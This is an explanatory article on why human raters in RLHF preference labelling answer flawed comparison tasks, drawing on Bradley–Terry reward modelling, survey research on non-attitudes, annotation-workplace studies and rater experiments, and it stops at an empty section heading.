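# Preference raters who accept flawed labelling tasks, and what their data do to reward models

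## How preference labels are collected, and how a labelling task can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer shows someone two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response, and then uses the scores to train the language model. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity or tact. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions.

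All of this depends on giving raters, the people paid to compare responses, sensible questions. A question can be flawed because the prompt is a request to explain an event that never happened, because both responses are useless, or because the rater can't follow the subject. Raters often answer anyway, and the developer's database stores the answer as a preference like any other.

### From prompt to trained model

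Training has three steps. First, the developer teaches a base model, which can only continue a text, to answer questions and follow instructions. Second, raters compare preference pairs, each made up of two model responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward model on their choices. Third, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this third step, where the reward model applies what it learned from their labels, including any errors, to new responses.

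Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, but a few projects have published theirs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 raters. The prompts came from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, and the two responses in a pair always came from different models. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They either chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other with no option for a tie, or selected "Neither response is valid". They also justified their choice in a sentence or two. For each pair, the team kept the three grades closest together and averaged them, dropping the pair if even those three were far apart. This left 40,476 pairs.

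Before training a reward model, developers commonly reduce a graded answer to a binary label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and a label for the preferred one. They usually don't record what the rater knew or whether she thought the question made sense. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, not necessarily correct.

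### The formula and the rater it assumes

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that can equally rank sports teams from their match results:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a three-point lead gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training uses the formula to fit the scores to the recorded choices. The reward model scores both responses in each stored pair, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), a penalty that shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

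The formula describes a rater who judges the quality of both responses on a single scale and usually picks the better one, making more mistakes when the two are close. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it also assumes preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that it doesn't matter which rater answered. Real people violate both assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cycles, in which a different attribute decides each comparison and C ends up beating A. It also cites a result that when raters differ in taste, working out the mix of tastes among them requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than choices between two.

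A more basic assumption is that the rater had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split this into three assumptions: each person holds a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling many answers recovers the true signal. They argue that researchers have worked hard on the pooling and mostly taken the other two for granted. They concede that the assumptions are reasonable for many comparisons, particularly when one response is clearly better. The assumptions fail when the task is flawed. The probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to one, so the outcome "this comparison makes no sense" can't be represented.

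### Five kinds of flawed task

A labelling task is flawed when a fault in the prompt, the responses, the criterion, the choice of rater or the form means that no preference the rater can select would be a valid judgement.

The most familiar kind of flawed task has a bad prompt. The prompt may rest on a false premise (an untrue assumption), refer to something the model never received, or ask for something the model cannot know. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues gave their raters include a request to "summarize the attached file: book.txt" with no file in the conversation, and a question about events 20 years ago to the day, put to a model that has no calendar. Raters are meant to flag both tasks, which means reporting that they should not be judged as they stand, and skip the rating. When a prompt has a false premise, raters still compare the responses and should generally prefer the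 one that addresses the mistake. This works as long as one of the two responses addresses it.

A good prompt can still come with two bad responses, as when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol and both responses give a wildly wrong number. It is harder here to tell whether the task is flawed, because one wrong answer can be less wrong than another, and Lambert notes that models can learn from pairs in which every response is incorrect if the labels are good. Wang and colleagues give raters an example in which the user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. One response names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other names England and gets both right. Spain won, in Berlin on 14 July, so the first response ranks higher despite having more mistakes, because it correctly answers the main question. Two bad responses make a task flawed only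 when both fail on the point the rater has to judge.

The criterion for choosing between responses can also be flawed. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that when raters are asked which response is more "helpful", one looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Two criteria can conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* examines UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset labelled by an AI model, GPT-4. Its raw labels score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, but a popular version combines them into one verdict, so one response is marked as better even when helpfulness conflicts with safety. Even experts can write unusable criteria. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote their own criteria for each prompt, with detailed guidelines, and the team still discarded 23% of instances because the criteria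 were invalid. It then discarded 15% for conflicting preferences.

A task is badly assigned when it reaches a rater who cannot judge the subject, so the same prompt can be sound for one rater and flawed for another. Wang and colleagues had their general raters flag anything that required real coding ability, while raters with software-engineering experience treated such prompts as routine. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about the opposite rule at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers evaluate answers from Google's Gemini models. Under the old guidance, workers were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, as Android Authority quoted it, they were not to skip such prompts and were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

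Finally, a rater may judge well while the form displays or stores the wrong thing, for instance by swapping the left and right responses when saving them. Staff at Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, found bad records in UltraFeedback when they sorted the examples by score. Responses with the top score of 10 had highly negative written critiques, and the staff narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. GPT-4 wrote those critiques, but a human rater's judgment can be recorded wrongly in the same way, and raters can't flag an error that occurs after they submit their answers.

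### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks: "How did England win Euro 2024?" A model might write any of the following.

| Response | Text | Treatment of the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | England won through solid defending and a late goal. | Accepts it, in one plain sentence |
| B | What a summer for England! A disciplined back line kept them in every match, fearless young forwards did the damage, and the manager's substitutions turned the final. | Accepts it, warmly and with more invented detail |
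| C | England did not win Euro 2024. Spain won it, in Berlin on 14 July 2024. | Corrects it |

The task is sound if the form pairs C with either A or B. The prompt still contains a falsehood, but a rater who knows the result or looks it up can correctly choose C. The task is flawed if the form shows only A and B and the only question is which response is better.

A forced choice makes the rater pick one response, with no option for a tie or for rejecting both. She can report that B is livelier or that A is better for being short, but not that England did not win, that both responses would mislead the user, or that a response she has never seen would beat them both. A scale of strength does not help, because "slightly better" describes the gap between A and B, not how good either is. Allowing ties does not help either, since two excellent responses would also be tied. If the form has a comment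 box, she could type the truth there, but the comment does not enter the Bradley–Terry formula. Some forms do let her refuse to choose. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used the label "Both bad / cannot judge", but this does not distinguish a pair of wrong answers from an item that a rater cannot reliably assess.

Three raters might all pick B for different reasons. One knows that Spain won and picks B as the better written of two false answers. Another believes that England won and finds B more informative. The third doesn't know who won and picks the longer answer. The dataset holds the same row for all three, with this prompt, B chosen and A rejected.

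Some comparisons of A and B are meaningful. B invents more than A does, so a rater asked which response contains fewer false statements could validly choose A, and one asked only about warmth could validly choose B. The problem arises when raters are asked a general question about quality and both responses fail at the main task.

### Disagreement, carelessness and fraud

Accepting a flawed task means choosing one of the offered answers instead of rejecting or reporting the task. Poor or puzzling labels can also have other causes, and a team that misidentifies the cause will choose the wrong fix.

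Raters can honestly disagree on a sound task. Careful raters will split between two accurate responses, one short and one detailed, and each label gives the developer some information about what people like. Raters can also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the team tested its models only on the "much better" ones. Developers can address disagreement by collecting more labels or by modelling different tastes separately. But collecting more labels on A and B, which are both false, would only make the preference for one of them look more certain.

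A careless rater picks without really reading. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes each such rater by a number q, the probability that she follows the Bradley–Terry formula rather than picking at random. Her chance of preferring A is then q·σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q)/2, so if q = 0.5, a 95% preference falls to about 73%. If the raters' work overlaps enough, an analyst can estimate q for each of them and give less weight to the worst. Attention checks are a cruder way to find careless raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete response pairs, failed checks or other abnormal behaviour. But a rater who accepts the England question may read every word, pass every check and agree with all her colleagues that B is better, and so look excellent when measured by q.

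Fraud is deceit about the work itself, as when a rater pastes in a chatbot's verdict or claims a degree she does not hold. Wang and colleagues prohibited copying AI-generated content, and the two firms that supplied their raters took measures to stop them from using language models. Identity checks and sanctions make sense against fraud, but not much against a rater who accepts a flawed task in good faith. She may accept it because she was instructed not to skip it, as GlobalLogic's raters reportedly were.

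Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels by what produced the answer, and they too recommend a different remedy for each kind. They would exclude non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the question, or give them less weight. For preferences that raters form on the spot, they recommend better elicitation, and for measurement artifacts, repairing the instrument or screening the raters. They would use only genuine preferences as an ordinary training signal. Their scheme helps with the labels, but different faults in the task can produce the same non-attitude. When a rater who knows no chemistry guesses between two chemistry answers, her guesses look much like carelessness in the data. Excluding them removes bad labels from the dataset, but the next chemistry question will produce another guess unless the project sends it to a chemist.

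## Why raters answer tasks they should reject

Raters accept flawed tasks for several separate reasons. Some come from how people answer questions of any kind, which survey researchers have studied since the 1960s. Others come from the job: who pays, who settles doubts and what raters lose by refusing. A developer can look for people who try harder if raters accept flawed tasks because they aren't trying, but that won't help if they accept them because they are trying to be useful.

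### Opinions that people do not hold

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same American voters from 1956, 1958 and 1960. He compared each person's answers to the same policy questions in different years and found correlations over two years of only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews Converse's work and the long argument it started.

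Converse doubted that many voters had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion had hardly moved, so changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. Answers four years apart were also typically as strongly correlated as answers two years apart, whereas real changes of mind should accumulate and weaken the correlation over time. He proposed instead a stark model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else picks at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 one. This prediction held almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and roughly for the others.

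In 1956 and 1960, the interviewers told these voters that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything. Many apparently guessed anyway. Converse thought they wanted to hide their ignorance or please the interviewer, or felt obliged to answer.

His critics agreed that few people had changed their minds, but they blamed the questions. Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews in 1975 and concluded that most of the error came from the questions rather than the respondents. Smith takes a middle position, in which opinions range from firm to vague to absent with no clear line between them. Zaller and Feldman (1992) later argued that most people answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. How a labelling project should respond depends on which account is right. Rewriting the question helps if the question was at fault, but not if the rater has no view on its subject, such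 as organic chemistry.

Asking people about something that does not exist is a more direct test for non-attitudes than checking whether their answers are unstable. In 1978, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents a question that began, "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" (quoted in Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*). There was no such Act, but 33% of the sample took a side, according to Smith. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and 26% to 31% gave opinions. When the polling firm YouGov later repeated the Public Affairs Act question in Britain, 9% wanted to repeal the Act and 9% wanted to keep it, Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*.

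People decline to answer much more often when the question explicitly offers that option. In Cincinnati, no more than about 10% expressed a view on the Act once the choices included "no opinion", according to the teaching page *Other problems with polls*. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" typically raises the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one American survey from 1978, 4.7% said they did not know where they stood between liberal and conservative when the interviewer did not mention that option, and 22.4% when the interviewer did. But some people who decline have views. In the election surveys, between a third and a half of the people who gave no usable answer were torn between the two sides, so raters would probably also use a "cannot judge" button on a labelling form for some close calls.

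People often judge subjects they know little about. In a study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 62% and 83% of those who did not know a basic fact about an issue still had an opinion on it, and people who had the fact wrong gave opinions as often as people who had it right. Smith warns against dismissing all these opinions as meaningless. Someone who opposes minimum wages on principle can answer a question about raising the minimum wage without knowing what it currently is. Similarly, a rater who knows no chemistry can still tell which of two chemistry answers is easier to read. Her judgement of readability becomes a problem when the project records it as a judgement of which answer is better.

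### Looking for a sensible question

The people who answered Schuman and Presser's questions were mostly not guessing at random. One question was about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have assumed from the name that it would control inflation, and they supported it because they genuinely opposed inflation.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same habit in Britain. A significant minority of their respondents gave opinions on policy issues that did not exist. They worked out what the question probably meant, then answered based on their party loyalties and the political debates of the time. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give such pseudo-opinions. Political knowledge had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Interest had a larger effect when the interviewer asked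 about it before the fictitious issue, possibly because people who have just called themselves interested feel they ought to have a view.

The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz explained behaviour of this kind by the rules of ordinary conversation. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker says is relevant, and they interpret unclear remarks in whatever way makes sense of them. Schwarz argued that people read questionnaires the same way, treating everything on the page, even the numbers on a rating scale, as a clue to what the researcher wants to know. Someone asked by a pollster about the fictitious Public Affairs Act therefore naturally assumes that it exists.

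A rater who knows that Spain won Euro 2024, but has to choose between the two responses that say England won, could conclude that the task is broken. She could also conclude that the developer knows who won and wants to find out which response is better written. This second reading is reasonable, since developers do sometimes want judgements of style alone. It leads her to choose the livelier response and believe she has done nothing wrong.

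Crowdworkers fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang et al., 2022), which describes a tool for designing crowdsourcing tasks, notes that workers given ambiguous instructions may fall back on similar tasks they have done before and form their own interpretation. A rater who has spent a month comparing responses for tone may therefore keep judging tone when the form asks only which response is "better".

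### Missing the mistake

A rater can also miss a false premise that she knows enough to spot. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson showed in 1981 that most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even though they know that it was Noah who had the ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it can persist even when people have been warned that some questions may be faulty.

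The illusion works because Moses resembles Noah, another old man from the early books of the Bible. Few people would miss the mistake if the question named Richard Nixon. The mistake in the prompt about England is easy to miss for the same reason. England did reach the final of Euro 2024 but lost to Spain, so most of the details fit what a football fan remembers. The task also directs the rater's attention to the two responses rather than to the question above them, and if both responses repeat the mistake, nothing on the screen contradicts it.

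Other raters stop too early to find the fault. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term "satisficing" to survey respondents who give a satisfactory answer because the best answer would take too much effort. A respondent should work out what the question means, search her memory, combine what she finds and choose an answer. A satisficer does some of these steps carelessly or skips them. She may take the first option that seems reasonable, or agree with whatever the question asserts.

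A rater can see in seconds which of two responses reads better, but may need several minutes to check the facts in both. If raters satisfice, we would therefore expect those in a hurry to accept a false premise. But the effect of low effort depends on which answer is easiest to give, and Krosnick lists "don't know" among the easy answers that satisficers give. If a form let raters dismiss a task with one click but made them explain every preference in writing, the same laziness could produce too many flags.

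### What the client wants

Unlike survey respondents, workers who label images for machine learning have an employer to please. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in mid-2019 at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The researchers watched the work, took part in some of it and conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger companies and engineers at a Berlin firm that buys labelled images. The Buenos Aires company employed around 200 people, most of them young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum of 1.70 US dollars an hour. The Sofia company relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture.

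In Buenos Aires, a prospective client asked several companies to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a petrol station, and planned to hire the one that did best. Unusually, the client let the workers choose the categories. One company's team started with five, then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several people worried that they did not know what the client expected. A quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". Miceli and colleagues conclude that the workers had stopped asking what the footage contained and were instead asking "what would the client want?"

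Workers did raise doubts. A reviewer named Elisabeth said that questions usually go from the worker to a reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. On an earlier project she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she decided that she had been wrong all along. Workers who learn to treat the client's answer as correct by definition will find it hard to report that a task makes no sense, because they will assume they have not yet understood what the client wants.

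The most troubling project was in Sofia, where a client wanted faces labelled in what looked like private photographs. Workers had to give each face a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no Middle Eastern category, although the workers came from the Middle East. The researchers repeatedly asked how anyone could assign such labels from a photograph. Ali, who managed the project, was puzzled by their interest. He found everything clear and remembered that no worker had asked him anything about it. Workers can evidently ask no questions about a task even when it has serious faults.

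Many of the workers, especially in Sofia, also did not know what their labels were for. Ali could not say why one client wanted damage outlined in photos of cars, and he had not asked. A rater in the same position cannot tell whether the England comparison is flawed, because that depends on whether the developer wants to measure accuracy or style.

The study by Miceli and colleagues establishes that workers in the companies they examined take doubts to a superior, who tries to work out what the client meant. The workers seldom discuss among themselves whether the labels make sense. The study cannot show how often workers accept flawed tasks, since it was not designed to count such cases. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies with a clear hierarchy, partly because they expected tensions over power to be easier to see there. The workers labelled images, which differs from comparing texts.

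### Faulty tasks and the cost of refusing them

Crowdworkers on open platforms have no team leader to ask, and they often meet faulty tasks. In August 2021, Jessica Huynh registered as a new worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small paid jobs, and looked at the available language and speech tasks at noon every day for a week. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) reports that 15 (27%) of the 56 different tasks she could open had faulty instructions. Twelve sets of instructions defined or illustrated only some of the categories, two did not help with the actual task, and one was ambiguous. The later paper on DialCrowd 2.0 gives the figure as 28%, apparently by adding up rounded percentages. Technical faults, such as an image that failed to load, affected 14 of the 56 tasks, including at least one that also had faulty instructions.

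This is a small sample, judged by one person over a single week, and it leaves out tasks that clients reserve for experienced workers. Raters can also sometimes judge a task whose instructions are incomplete. But if about a quarter of tasks have faulty instructions, working around faults becomes part of the job. A worker who refused every imperfect task would give up a lot of income, and many of these tasks already paid badly. Workers reported the pay for 54 tasks from that week, and 24 of those paid less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Huynh and colleagues suggest that workers who need money take such tasks anyway and save time by reading the instructions less carefully.

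Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked workers on the same platform about unclear tasks. They collected 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Of the remaining workers, 31.6% said difficulty in understanding a task affects how much effort they put in, and 26.3% said it affects whether they start at all. Neither reaction produces a flag, because workers who put in less effort still submit an answer, and those who skip the task leave it for someone else, quite possibly someone less selective.

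The workers named sentiment analysis and subjective ratings, which resemble preference comparisons, as common sources of confusion. For such questions, 69.1% wanted to know their purpose, and 50% wanted more context. Like the workers in Buenos Aires, they were trying to work out what the client wanted.

Workers who give unusual answers also risk having their work rejected. When a client on Mechanical Turk rejects a worker's submission, she earns nothing for it and her approval rating falls. Many clients admit only workers with very high ratings, so a few rejections can also keep her out of future jobs. Huynh and colleagues found reports of rejected work for 10 of the 72 clients that workers had reviewed, and four of those clients had rejected more than a quarter of submissions. Some clients reject a whole batch after discovering that their own task was faulty.

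Ordinary quality checks can add to the pressure to answer flawed tasks. DialCrowd 2.0 measures how well each worker agrees with the others and flags anyone whose working time is far from the average. These are sensible ways to find bots and careless workers, but they could also single out the one rater who stopped to look up who won Euro 2024, because she took longer than the others and then disagreed with them.

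### Instructions not to skip

Sometimes the employer tells raters to accept the task. The clearest reported case is GlobalLogic's rule that its Gemini raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. According to Engadget, workers who rated such a prompt had to note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could now skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing or if it had harmful content that required special consent forms. They could presumably still skip a request to summarise a file that nobody attached, but not a question about a drug's side effects, even if they had no medical knowledge. One worker objected that skipping had been a way to pass the prompt to someone better able to judge it.

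Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, since raters were to judge only what they understood. This is partly fair, because people can judge the layout of a medical answer without medical training, and a note about missing expertise would let Google discount the rest of the rating. But Google did not say what it does with the notes. Its reply also makes the episode poor evidence about reward models, since we know that a large labelling operation told its raters to accept tasks they could not fully judge, but not that anyone trained Gemini on the results.

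### Whether care protects a rater

Of these causes, only satisficing clearly predicts that careful raters will accept fewer flawed tasks. If low effort were the main problem, attention checks and better recruitment would solve most of it. In their paper on preference data, Ghafouri and colleagues report that raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items still rated other items inconsistently, and that the inconsistencies varied with the wording and the type of content. This evidence concerns unstable ratings rather than flawed tasks, but it suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation.

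Reading carefully should protect raters somewhat against the Moses illusion, but less than one might hope, because they feel no doubt that would prompt them to check. Care doesn't help a rater who doesn't know the subject and has no way to decline the task. If she is comparing two chemistry answers, she will have to guess which is better, however carefully she reads them.

Conversational norms could make careful raters more likely than others to accept a flawed task, because they work harder to find out what the questioner meant. Sturgis and Smith found that politically interested people gave more pseudo-opinions, but this is only indirect evidence, since interest in politics is not the same as care in answering. The explanation based on workplace authority predicts most firmly that careful raters will accept more flawed tasks. In a company where good work means giving clients what they want,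 the most conscientious workers will try hardest to do so, and a GlobalLogic rater who followed her instructions to the letter would have accepted prompts that a less obedient colleague skipped.

### Whether survey findings apply to comparing two texts

Much of this evidence comes from surveys, and it may apply less well to preference data. People asked about an imaginary law have nothing to judge, whereas a rater comparing two complete texts is at least reacting to something real. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than stating an abstract preference, and they expect non-attitudes mainly where raters must judge unfamiliar, abstract or value-laden qualities. Raters can still be inconsistent about concrete text, however. One person in their data gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and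 100 points out of 100 on three occasions.

People can also choose between real options without knowing enough about them. Miller and Krosnick (1998) studied this in elections, where a sense of civic duty may lead people to vote in contests they know little about. In Ohio's 1992 elections, the order of the names on the ballot affected the result in 48% of 118 races. Being listed first nearly always helped, by an average of 2.5 percent. The effect was stronger when voters had less information, as in races with little publicity or where the ballot did not show the candidates' parties. Two full responses give a rater much more information than a ballot gives a voter, so position on the screen should matter most when the responses are very similar or when she cannot follow either of them.

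We can't use survey percentages, such as the third of people in Cincinnati who took a side on an imaginary law, to estimate how many raters accept flawed tasks. If a form requires a choice and has no way to skip, everyone who completes the task accepts it, whatever they think of it. A rater's psychology matters only when the form allows her to refuse, and even then her pay and instructions affect whether she does.

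The objection is right that random guessing should be less common when raters have real texts to compare, but this does not show that they will reject flawed tasks. A rater can honestly prefer one text for a reason the developer did not mean to ask about, much as the name of the Monetary Control Act gave people a reason to support it. Someone who likes lively writing will choose the livelier of two false accounts of England's victory, and would probably do so again next week. Because her preference is real and stable, it would pass a check for non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question cannot expose a rater who consistently applies a different criterion from the one intended.

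## What crowdworkers do with flawed comparisons

Researchers could measure how often crowdworkers accept flawed tasks by mixing false-premise prompts, or pairs in which both responses are invalid, into ordinary preference work, giving raters a way to flag them, and counting the flags. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest ones planted a single bad response in a pair, misinformed raters about their own choices, or compared the scores a rater gave the same item on different occasions. Researchers have learned a lot from these experiments about how raters judge, but none of them measured how often raters accept flawed tasks.

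Crowdworkers can spot false premises when that is their job. *CREPE* (2022) collected questions, some of which rest on false presuppositions. It tested candidates on 20 questions it had already labelled, and selected 30 workers who recognised the false presuppositions and wrote well. Two workers labelled each question, and a smaller group settled disagreements. But an ordinary preference rater is looking for the better response, and may never consider whether the question makes sense.

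### Bad responses that raters catch and miss

The closest thing to a planted flaw is an attention check in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, saw two responses to a prompt at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced response lower than the other one more than 97% of the time.

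These pairs still had a valid answer because the other response addressed the prompt. Hosking and colleagues did not plant pairs in which both responses were misplaced, although raters could have recorded that problem by giving both a 1.

In a small validation exercise, *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a remembered preference, had two annotators select all the acceptable candidate replies in each of 400 situations, with the option of selecting none. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, and both found none in 20 of those. So people do sometimes reject every reply when the form lets them, but these two agreed on doing so in fewer than half of those 46 situations. Nobody had made the replies bad on purpose, so we can't tell which annotator was right when they disagreed.

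Raters were much worse at finding false statements than at finding misplaced responses. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly told the models to write either cautiously or assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the examples themselves.

| Tone requested from the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
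| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special request | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses had the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The researchers' subset was small and the researchers knew what they were testing, but the gaps are large. In the England example, response B describes the victory with complete confidence, and raters seem most likely to miss a falsehood in this kind of response.

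The rating form also influenced the scores. Overall scores followed the listed errors more closely when raters had first checked for those errors than when they had only judged quality, an effect Hosking and colleagues call priming. Raters' general impressions also affected their judgments of specific errors. They marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

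The experiment can't show whether raters would object to a bad prompt, because the instructions told them to "judge the responses, not the prompt". It also used models from 2023, whose mistakes may have been easier to find than those of current models.

### A choice the rater never made

Another experiment tested whether raters object when the form tells them something false. Its method comes from psychological research on choice blindness, the failure to notice being given something other than what one chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and 70% were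 still unnoticed by the end, according to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the wrong face had.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the trick to preference labelling. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of these comparisons, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to explain why. Six times it was the response the rater had chosen, and four times it was the one they had just rejected. The page didn't label the response A or B or show the other response.

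Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 workers let all four pass. Their explanations for the other 182 varied:

- In 71 cases they wrote something vague, such as "Good response. I like it".
- In 69 cases they described the response they had really chosen, although it was no longer on the screen.
- In 42 cases they described the response they had rejected and gave reasons for preferring it.

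In one of these 42, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater had chosen an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

Raters did not object to 91% of the swaps, but they may have noticed some of these. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations, and counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had chosen. Nine workers who had never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice also suggest that many raters remembered something of it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a 2025 study, reports pupil and behavioural evidence that people covertly detect some swaps.

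A rater who notices a flaw in a comparison but doesn't report it leaves the same record as one who never noticed. Wu argues that the difference therefore doesn't matter to a labelling project, but it does affect the remedy, because the first rater may need an easier way to report flaws, while the second needs help with checking.

The result is also not an error rate for preference labels, because labelling platforms do not normally swap a rater's answer after she gives it, and the raters in the experiment had already made their real choices before the false page appeared. Wu tested whether people accept a false report of their own choice, which is different from accepting a bad prompt. In both cases the screen shows something untrue and the rater works with it. But it is fairly reasonable to trust the screen over one's memory of a minor choice between two unfamiliar texts, while a rater who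 is asked how England won Euro 2024 can look up the result. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both responses visible, which would make a swap easier to notice.

In 42 of Wu's 200 cases, raters wrote a specific, sensible justification for a choice they had not made. The explanations for undetected swaps were also no shorter or slower to write than those for choices the raters had made. Some projects, including NVIDIA's, ask raters to justify each choice in writing, but they can't assume from a plausible reason for choosing B that the rater had a real preference or thought the England comparison made sense.

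Wu's raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is low even for this dataset, where researchers and the original raters had agreed 63% of the time. We can't infer from it how many comparisons were flawed, because raters also disagree on sound ones.

### What raters read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, watched raters read pairs from the same dataset. They blurred the text and had 300 Prolific workers reveal it with the mouse, a few words at a time, while software recorded every movement. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs. They agreed with the existing labels 59% of the time, much like Wu's raters.

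The workers often decided before reaching the end of the responses. They skipped words mostly towards the end, and skipped more of the response they rejected. They read a slightly larger share of the prompt than of the responses, but returned to it in only about a quarter of cases, compared with 38% for the response they chose. This could matter when the prompt contains a false premise, because a rater first reads the prompt before seeing what the responses claim, and if a response then makes her doubt the question, she usually doesn't go back to it.

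Raters sometimes choose a response even after reading something odd in it. In one comparison, a user had asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other recommended mayonnaise and added that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The recording shows a rater lingering on the remark about weapons, evidently reading it, and then choosing that response for reasons we don't know.

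Skimming also did not predict disagreement. Raters who agreed with each other read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were slightly slower, perhaps because they found the choice difficult. Reading with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so raters might skip more in this experiment than they would at work.

### The same item on different occasions

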